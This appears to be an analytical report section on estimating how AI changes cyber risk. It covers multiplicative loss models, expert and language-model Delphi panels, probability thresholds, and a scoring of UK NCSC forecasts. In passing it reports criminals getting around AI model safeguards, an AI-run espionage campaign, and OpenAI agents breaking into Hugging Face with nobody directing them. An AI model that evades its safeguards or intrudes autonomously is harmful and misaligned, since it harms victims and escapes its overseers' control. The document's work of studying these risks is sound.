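expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The team picked the tactics each attack needs and assumed that the attack fails if any one of them fails, so the probabilities of success for each tactic multiply, as they do for the steps of a simulated network attack.

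The team then estimated every factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They used police and government reports, security companies' figures and past cases, and had one outside expert review each model. Most of the data came from the previous two or three years, which Murray and colleagues treat as a period before attackers widely used AI. That assumption is reasonable for hacking itself, since in May 2024 GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. It is less convincing for phishing, because criminals could already use ChatGPT to write emails for most of that time. If some of the baseline phishing already involved AI, the model will either understate AI's effect or count part of it twice.

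### From a test score to a changed factor

Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often for using multiple-choice questions or relying on an AI model to grade the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether a model can detect, exploit or patch vulnerabilities, using 40 real ones from programs that pay researchers to report flaws.

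The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and chose five to mark points on a scale. It ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so the team merged four rankings made by a language model and had an expert check part of the result. Estimators then imagined an AI that could solve tasks up to a given task's difficulty but no harder, and estimated each factor if attackers could use that AI freely.

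The team collected these estimates from people through a modified Delphi study. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every factor and every level of AI, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay in between, and their reasons. The experts then discussed one another's answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and made a second and final set of estimates.

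This took so much work that the experts covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against a small company. That model alone required 50 estimates per expert per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For the other attacks, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some gave narrow ranges even when they were far from everyone else.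 They could still be right, since nobody knows the true values.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of losses. All the values in each round come from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest.

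### A worked multiplication

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 criminal groups carry out a certain kind of attack, and AI helps them a little with everything.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | ×1.3 | 21% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | ×1.5 | 32% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | ×1.5 | 32% |
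| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | ×1.2 | 15% |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $175.5 million | ×3.5 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than half, yet the expected loss more than triples. A developer who measured only the chance of success would see an increase of 2.5 percentage points and might reasonably call it minor. The last column uses Murray and colleagues' way of dividing the credit, which works with logarithms because the factors multiply:

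share = log(change in the factor) / log(change in the total)

Errors in the estimates multiply too. Suppose each of the four figures with AI could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the comparable range for the total is a factor of 2^√4, or four, in either direction. The expected loss could then be anywhere from $44 million to $702 million. With ten factors, as in the ransomware model, the same calculation gives a factor of about nine. If the errors all go in the same direction, because the estimator overestimates or underestimates the danger from AI in general, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16 with only four factors, giving a range from $11 million to $2.8 billion.

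### What the nine models suggest

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench tasks and an OpenAI coding agent scored 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that had saturated both benchmarks.

| Attack | Attacker's level | Target | Estimated risk with 2025's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
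| Invoice fraud through phishing | 1 | Small firms, regional banks | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Higher |
| Stealing and selling access to networks | 2 | Small and medium firms | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Small and medium firms | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Large firms | Lower |
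| Sabotage | 4 | Regional electricity supplier | Higher |
| Sabotage | 4 | Major electricity supplier | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Large weapons contractor | Lower |

It would be wrong to conclude that AI makes seven ninths of cybercrime worse, because the team had chosen attacks in which it expected AI to help. The two falls are more surprising. Claude's stated reason was that the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the modellers found another cause, which is that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This matters because of the formula they used to get an average from a range:

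mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the most likely baseline damage per attack is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $15 million and a mean of $4 million. If Claude then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million, with a range of $2 million to $3 million, the mean is $2.5 million. The modelled mean falls by more than a third even though Claude's estimate of the most likely damage has risen. So at least part of the apparent fall in espionage and large-company ransomware is probably an artefact.

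In the small-company ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Two factors that are each 70% lower make the total eleven times smaller, and the human experts did estimate increases in total risk that could be more than ten times Claude's. They also thought very large losses were much more likely, which put their mean above the middle half of the simulated results. If Claude was equally cautious about the other attacks, the risks in those models are too low.

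None of the four factors explained most of the change across the models, and whether the attackers were amateurs or spies made no consistent difference. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor, because Claude estimated that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit attackers. The attack frameworks that spread in autumn 2026 cast some doubt on that estimate, because they let a few people attack many targets.

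The team included small and large targets for both ransomware and sabotage, which let it look for signs that AI helps attackers move up to better-defended victims. It found no clear signs of this for ransomware. For sabotage, the number of attackers targeting major electricity suppliers grew faster than the number targeting regional ones, but the number of successful attacks grew faster against regional suppliers.

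The estimated risks were significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the ranges generally widened. For example, in the case of the major electricity supplier, Claude reasoned that the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits but that such an AI probably could. This level of capability was hypothetical when the team wrote the paper, but given what GPT-6 Astra can do, the higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

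All the figures assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues could have multiplied the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, but left this out because people could still get past the safeguards of even the best models. That was a fair simplification in 2025. It is less accurate now that OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced abilities, but will be accurate again if an open-weight model matches those abilities.

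### Replacing the experts with language models

Human panels are slow. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and a well-known risk assessment of five US nuclear plants took several hundred experts several years. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether panels of language models could produce estimates in minutes. Both work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, and Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI cyber models.

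Each panel has five instances of one model, either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, each prompted to answer as a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each instance gives an estimate with reasons, and another instance summarises the arguments without attribution. The five then revise their estimates, and the average of the revised estimates is the panel's answer.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on scores that were already known. They hid an AI agent's benchmark score and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and a description of each agent. They did this for 16 agents on Cybench, 12 on CyberGym (a test with 1,507 vulnerabilities in open-source software) and 10 on three kinds of BountyBench task. The correlation between the predicted and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

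To test whether the panels were reasoning or just filling in a pattern, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions. On Cybench the correlation fell to about zero or below, which is good evidence that the panels had been using what they knew about the agents. On BountyBench it stayed at about 0.82, but averaging the other agents' scores on the same kind of task gave 0.79, so the high correlation there is less impressive.

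The second comparison used an earlier SaferAI study, in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The chance without AI was 25%, and the panels gave an estimate for each of five levels of AI. The table shows the average difference between the answers.

| Estimates compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Human panel A and human panel B | 16.6 percentage points |
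| GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 points |

Both language models were closer to panel A than panel B was. The two panels differed by 16.6 points on average and GPT-5.1 differed from panel A by 5.0, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from panel B by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than panel A, which gave higher estimates than panel B, so Opus was probably almost 30 points from panel B. Nobody knows which human panel was more accurate, or whether either was close to the truth.

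Lorenz and Fritz caution that their tests can show an estimator is unreliable, but an estimator that passes may still be wrong about quantities no one can measure. Someone estimating a hidden benchmark score can compare it with known scores above and below it. One panellist, for example, placed GPT-4o at around 30% because it seemed weaker than one model and stronger than another. There is no comparable data on how many ransomware gangs would exist with better or worse AI.

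Scalable Delphi's checks also covered only percentages. SaferAI found that a language model's probabilities were close to those of human experts, but its estimates of numbers and damage were far lower. Scalable Delphi's good results therefore do little to resolve the largest disagreement in SaferAI's models. High correlation can also hide a consistent error, since estimates that were all half the true values would still correlate perfectly with them. Lorenz and Fritz could rule this out for benchmark scores by plotting predictions against results, but there are no results to plot for the success rate of a novel attack.

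Agreement between people and language models is also weak evidence because both learn from the same published reports. If security companies exaggerate a threat, both may repeat the exaggeration. Five instances of the same model are even less independent. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, the estimates moved by only two or three points. They took this to mean that the Delphi procedure matters more than the personas. It could equally mean that the five instances give roughly the same answer whatever their persona, in which case a narrow spread of answers is a poor measure of how certain the estimate is.

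### A threshold with probabilities

Jackson and colleagues, at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, reviewed the thresholds that AI companies had published. They objected to the vague wording, which the Frontier Model Forum also admits, and to the sharp yes-or-no limits. They also objected that concentrating on novel attacks could distract from AI's effect on ordinary ones.

A few companies have used numerical thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, set one at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure. In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the speed of important cyber tasks. The company later removed this criterion, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

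Their own sample threshold is met when a model's knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods enough to outpace defenders, or to change the threat rapidly or dramatically. They concede that this has some of the faults they criticise. They mainly propose supporting the threshold's wording with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading into it. For phishing, the variables include how believable the messages are, who sends them, how many of them defences detect and how fast defenders adapt. SaferAI also expressed its models as Bayesian networks, but without variables for how defenders respond.

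When new evidence arrives, the network updates the probabilities. To take an invented example, suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that AI has sharply increased the volume of phishing. They then see a jump in complaints, which they would have expected with a probability of 60% if this were true and 20% if it were not:

P(increase, given the jump) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%

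A threshold could then be a probability, such as a 50% chance that the risk is intolerable, and developers could see themselves approaching it. Jackson and colleagues don't say what the figure should be. They think society has to decide how much risk is intolerable, because statistics can't answer that question. They suggest testing such a network by giving it only earlier data and checking whether it would have predicted attacks like the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025. The test is sensible, and the attacks on governments in late 2026 could now serve as another case. It would need many cases to be convincing, though, because a network with enough variables can be adjusted to fit two or three.

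### The missing baseline

Jackson and colleagues also found that most companies judge a new model's risk against existing AI models. The researchers would prefer a comparison with a world without AI, because otherwise each small increase can seem acceptable. If every new model adds 10% to the harm done with the previous one, harm more than doubles after eight new models.

Estimating the harm AI adds requires an estimate of the harm that would occur without it, and even the present total is uncertain. Murray and colleagues put the yearly damage from cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, citing an article whose title gives a possible total of $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion by the end of 2025. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in reported losses for 2025. These figures cover different things, and the largest is about 70 times the smallest. Narrower estimates can also be uncertain.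 GovAI's baseline for data-damaging worms, about $1 billion a year, is based on only two events.

A regulator who decided that a model must not cause "10% more harm" would struggle to tell whether it had. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, 10% is $50 billion, and estimates of the total differ by far more than that. Following one consistent series over time avoids some of this problem, but such series are volatile. The FBI's figure grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Ransomware payments exceeded $1 billion in 2023 and then fell by 36% in 2024, according to reports by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that Murray and colleagues used for their baselines. If reported losses rise by 30% next year, the whole rise could be ordinary growth, or ordinary growth could be 18%, with a 10% increase from AI on top.

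A large effect would be easier to see in loss statistics. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, the modellers will know they have to revise it. But developers can't use these statistics to enforce a strict limit on harm, and by the time the statistics confirmed a tenfold rise, people would already have suffered the losses. To enforce a 10% limit, a developer would have to rely on the risk model's own estimate or on controlled trials that compare attackers with and without AI.

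### False precision and outdated tests

An obvious objection is that these models turn guesses into exact-looking figures. Nine people and a language model can differ by a factor of ten in their estimates about one kind of ransomware attack, so an expected loss in dollars may give a regulator more confidence than the estimators themselves have.

Murray and colleagues reply that the uncertainty exists either way, and that words such as "significant" only hide it. Once someone has published a number for each factor, an expert who disagrees can say which one is wrong and by how much. They also advise against basing decisions on the exact figures at present, and recommend using the results to compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling. Jackson and colleagues add that a full probability distribution is less misleading than a single score.

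The first part of this reply is persuasive, because people can argue about whether there are 100 ransomware gangs or 300 much more easily than about whether a model's help is "meaningful". The claim that the results are at least good for showing direction is harder to accept, because two of the nine directions may have come partly from the shape of Claude's ranges. A distribution also protects against overconfidence only if its ranges reflect how wrong the estimates might be. The language models gave the narrowest ranges and supplied the estimates for eight of the nine attacks.

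Benchmarks also become outdated. The best models went from solving about an eighth of Cybench to more than half in under a year and a half. Once a benchmark is saturated, SaferAI's method gives every better model the same estimate. The modellers tried to delay this by choosing benchmarks that were far from saturated and by asking about levels of AI that did not exist yet. For a while, then, a developer can apply the estimates to a new model using only its scores, without a new panel.

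Eventually, though, someone has to choose harder tests and collect all the estimates again. Even before then, the benchmarks are a poor match for some attacks. Neither tests deception, so the phishing model, which showed the largest rise, uses an AI's hacking ability as a proxy for its ability to fool people. The baselines also need regular revision as attackers change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware gang Cl0p, which used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it.

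The best argument for developing panels of language models is that they would make this much updating practical. As with human panels, researchers could use short-term questions to test how far to trust them. For example, they could ask both kinds of panel to forecast next year's average ransom and see which came closer.

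## Government and committee assessments

Surveys and risk models rely mostly on published evidence, but intelligence agencies can also use secret evidence about what particular attackers are doing and planning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published three assessments of how AI will change the cyber threat, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Enough time has passed to check some of the judgements in the first two.

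### How analysts reach a judgement

The NCSC's assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and open sources, and consults experts from government, industry and other countries. It publishes its key judgements, its assumptions and a summary of its reasoning, but not the classified evidence. When Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, presented the May 2025 assessment, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor.

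*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, sorts attackers into three groups and estimates how much AI would help each over the following two years. On its scale, "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
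| Studying the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deception, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from a low base) |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from a low base) |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The analysts expected AI to help attackers mostly with deceiving people and with finding and processing valuable data. They assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society, and warned that one could change the outlook for malware and zero-days. Because they stated this assumption, readers can tell when to stop relying on the forecast. But people could argue for years about whether such a breakthrough had happened, so the assumption could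 also be used to excuse almost any large forecasting error.

The NCSC also named increases in the number, complexity and impact of attacks as signs that would show attackers had learned to use AI well. These are poor indicators because all three can increase for other reasons, such as a war or a new criminal business model.

### The probability yardstick

NCSC analysts express their confidence with the probability yardstick, a fixed scale that the UK intelligence community shares. Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities:

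| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some of these phrases may mislead ordinary readers. A "realistic possibility" is less likely than not to happen, though the phrase sounds like a warning. An "unlikely" event still has a chance of about one in three or four. The ranges also have gaps, so an analyst who puts the chance at 78% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely".

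The NCSC's judgements can in principle be scored because its probability yardstick is a fixed scale. If its analysts are well calibrated, 80–90% of the things they call highly likely should happen. Scoring also requires agreement on whether each thing happened, which the yardstick doesn't help to establish.

The key judgements in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, contain seven probability phrases, five of which are "almost certainly". One judgement is that AI will almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion "more effective and efficient". This would be true if a few criminals wrote phishing emails slightly faster. Forecasters can nearly always reach 95% confidence by making a claim loose enough, so a long list of correct forecasts of this kind is weak evidence of their skill.

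### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The NCSC changed its view most on finding vulnerabilities. In January 2024, it thought AI was likely to help with vulnerability research and exploit development, but that both would still depend on human experts in the near term. It also thought any limited uplift was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable. By May 2025, it considered AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development highly likely to be the most significant AI development in cyberattacks. In November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that long-tolerated vulnerabilities "can now be discovered and exploited at a scale that was once unimaginable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

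The agency also changed its view of who benefits. In 2024 it expected novices to gain most from better deception and advanced uses to stay with well-resourced groups. In 2025 it still thought that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in the near term, but it expected skilled criminals to get around models' safeguards and sell AI tools as a service. The distinction between states and everyone else was less clear than this suggests, since later that year the group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state ran its espionage campaign with a commercial coding tool.

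The NCSC has been much more consistent about whether AI creates new kinds of attack. In 2024 Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called attackers' use of AI "evolutionary, not revolutionary", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*. In 2025 the agency expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, but added that AI systems connected to company data give attackers another way in. In November 2026 Horne also said that AI had not invented new ways to attack.

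This has been a good forecast, but it can give false comfort. The threat can become much worse even if the NCSC's judgement is right, because an old technique does far more damage if one person can use it against thousands of companies.

### How the forecasts have fared

The NCSC published its third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), alongside its annual review on 3 November. The table shows judgements from the 2024 and 2025 assessments and two from the review, with outcomes as of early December 2026.

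| Date | Claim | Stated probability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Serious incidents rose, but AI's share is unknown |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | No clear public case, so probably right |
| January 2024 | Better access for novices will contribute to the ransomware threat | Likely | Nobody can separate this from other causes |
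| May 2025 | AI tools will give more states and other groups the means to break into systems | Highly likely | Right |
| May 2025 | AI will increase attacks through existing techniques, not new ones | Highly likely | Right so far |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 | Unlikely | Disputed |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | No agreed measure |
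| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
| November 2026 | AI-powered malware will feature in ransomware against UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |

The claim about volume in the first row is hard to score. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025. Jarnecki (2025) reports in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* that "highly significant" incidents, which have a serious impact on government, people or the economy, rose by 50%. Both increases fit the forecast, but neither figure shows how many of these attacks used AI. In the foreword to its annual review, the NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were using AI to increase "the volume and impact of cyber attacks", almost the same words as its forecast. The NCSC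 was in effect assessing its own forecast, and it gave no count there to support the claim.

The forecast about wider access was largely accurate. The attack frameworks of autumn 2026 gave people with ordinary skills the use of AI agents, and some attackers reached closed models through illegally resold access. The agency had described something close to this resale in May 2025, when it wrote that skilled criminals were highly likely to look for ways around the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration-testing tools.

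The disputed forecast is about full automation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them, and in December AISI reported that two models had solved its Zero Energy range unaided. Neither event matches the forecast exactly, because the agents at Hugging Face weren't working for an attacker, Zero Energy was a simulation in which the models started inside the network, and the NCSC never defined "advanced". But the Hugging Face intrusion appears to contradict the NCSC's other statement, made without a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

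Three of the forecasts are clear enough for a rough Brier score (lower is better), using the midpoint of each range:

advanced uses before 2025, 30%, did not happen: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

wider access to AI tools, 85%, happened: (0.85 − 1)² = 0.02

full automation by 2027, 30%, happened if Hugging Face counts: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The average is 0.20 if the Hugging Face attack counts, and 0.07 if it doesn't and no other attack qualifies before the deadline, so the NCSC's record looks about three times worse depending on a disputed definition. The agency could fairly reply that events it calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten. It also warned in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely", which was sensible but consistent with almost any outcome.

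### AI-powered ransomware by 2028

The NCSC's best-known current forecast is that AI-powered malware is highly likely (80–90%) to feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. The strength of this claim depends on what the agency means by "AI-powered". The term could cover code that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, code that consults a model while it runs, or code that an AI agent chose and installed. Code written with a chatbot's help may already have been used in such an attack without investigators noticing, because finished code doesn't always show who or what wrote it.

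Critical national infrastructure is also a broad category. The government has designated 13 sectors, including transport, water, energy and defence, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* notes that the warning also covers food, healthcare and finance. One qualifying attack in any of these sectors would be enough to make the forecast correct. If 50 ransomware attacks each had an independent 4% chance of using AI-powered malware, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. These figures are illustrative, not the NCSC's, but they show that the forecast could be right even if nearly all ransomware gangs kept using conventional malware. The forecast also doesn't specify how much damage an attack must cause, so one that a hospital stopped within minutes might count just as much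 as one that closed it for a month.

The deadline is unclear too. "By 2028" could mean by the start of 2028, 14 months after the forecast, or by the end, 26 months after. If the monthly risk is constant, an 85% chance over 26 months implies a 64% chance over 14 months. On the yardstick, 64% is "likely" instead of "highly likely".

The forecast about states has similar problems. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals". But the NCSC had said in January 2024 that all types of attacker, including states, were already using AI to some degree. The new forecast therefore adds little except the word "routinely", and no one could score it unless the NCSC said how often "routinely" means.

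A scorable version might give the probability that, by 31 December 2028, the NCSC will confirm a ransomware attack that stopped an essential service for at least two hours and used malware that queried an AI model while running. That probability would almost certainly be lower than 80%. This version would also be more useful to a hospital, which doesn't need to prepare differently if a criminal uses a chatbot to write ordinary malware.

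### How the probabilities get lost

The yardstick helps only if readers see the exact phrase. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without giving a probability. techUK, a trade association, changed "highly likely" to "likely" in its summary, which lowers the chance on the yardstick from 80–90% to 55–75%.

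ITPro reported that infrastructure was likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks, probably by hostile states. This seems to combine two separate forecasts, one about ransomware, which Infosecurity Magazine attributes to financially motivated hackers, and one about China and Russia.

In June, Horne said that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI. The introduction to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* drops the qualification and says that hackers "will" do so.

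Horne doesn't always use the yardstick's terms. In November he told an audience that the country faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". "Real prospect" isn't on the scale, so a listener can't tell whether he meant 40% or 90%. Eastern Eye reports that he expected the rise in the coming months, which gives the public a rough date for checking the warning.

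### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which has two of the agencies) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

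Events since then fit the warning. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical ten weeks later, and Zero Energy, which AISI had expected to hold for much longer, fell within six months. But the statement includes no probability or evidence, doesn't define the event it predicts, and sets no upper limit on "months". It also came after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so readers can't tell whether the agencies had secret information or had drawn the same conclusion as everyone else.

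The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' statement makes more sense as advice than as a forecast. The agencies used it to urge company leaders to patch faster, replace unsupported systems and rehearse their response to an attack, and acknowledged that none of this was new. A precise probability would probably have made little difference to whether a board paid for these measures, and "months, not years" is easy to remember.

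Horne signed the Five Eyes statement, but it seems at odds with his other forecast from the same month, in which he expected attackers to need until 2028. Both can be right, because the statement is mainly about what models can do and the forecast is about what attackers do with them. But a hospital director who read both would reasonably wonder whether to replace old equipment this year or next.

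### Attack against defence

A forecast of harm also has to allow for defenders' use of AI. In 2024 the NCSC expected this to offset some of the threat, but said more work was needed to know how much. By May 2025 it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, so it thought there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't.

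If the agency is right, a bank that uses AI to find its own flaws may become safer while a clinic with old software becomes easier to attack. Asking whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall would then be misleading, because average losses could stay flat while the clinic's risk doubled. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to identify and fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", which will be much easier for the bank than for the clinic.

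The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, addressed the balance between attack and defence in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). The report is a rapid expert consultation, a format designed to be quicker than the Academies' full committee studies. It covers the measurement of risk and capability before attack and defence, and another chapter covers threats from the deployment and use of AI systems. Starting with measurement makes sense because judging which side is gaining requires comparable measures of both. Most tests used in cyber forecasting measure attack, and a model's score on finding flaws is little help in predicting how many companies will install the fixes.

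### What secret evidence adds

Government intelligence is most valuable for questions about intent. According to The Next Web, the NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and judged it highly likely that China intends to do so. Benchmarks can't measure intent, and experts in GovAI's worm survey disagreed widely about what states would be willing to do. The agency also tracks what particular groups do. Its 2026 review describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's security service. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power. It makes the threat of a Russian attack on another country's grid much more credible, though it isn't evidence about AI.

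Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the NCSC's ransomware forecast, which might come from intercepted plans or from the same public trends that other forecasters use. If it comes from intercepted plans, it is valuable new evidence, but otherwise it adds very little to what AISI has published. Even a reader who trusts the NCSC completely would want to know the forecast's source before combining it with anyone else's.

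The earlier assessments seem to have been too cautious. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give states minimal help in moving through networks. That is hard to reconcile with a campaign less than two years later in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate. The NCSC's 2025 judgement on full automation now looks like an underestimate too. Two underestimates are weak evidence of a consistent bias, but AISI's forecasts were also too low.

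The NCSC also has some incentive to overstate the threat. Part of its job is to persuade organisations to spend money on security, and people will blame it more for a missed attack than for a warning that came to nothing. If its warnings work, they may also prevent the attacks they predict. The 2025 assessment handles this well in its forecast about critical systems, which is conditional on defences lagging or staying the same, but the 2028 forecast about ransomware, as the agency has publicised it, has no such condition.

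The NCSC could answer some of these doubts without revealing its sources. It has the secret evidence to check whether many of its past judgements came true, so it could publish a score for each one when its deadline passes. So far it has issued each new assessment before the period covered by the previous one ended, which makes it easy for everyone to skip checking the earlier one.

Even honest scoring would not make the assessments more timely. The second came 15 months after the first, and the third 18 months after the second. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a rate that would increase it about fourteenfold in 18 months. In December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, advice that also applied to the agency's own assessment of May 2025. His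 brief forecast about open models in the same post gave hospitals and companies more information about the coming year than that assessment did.
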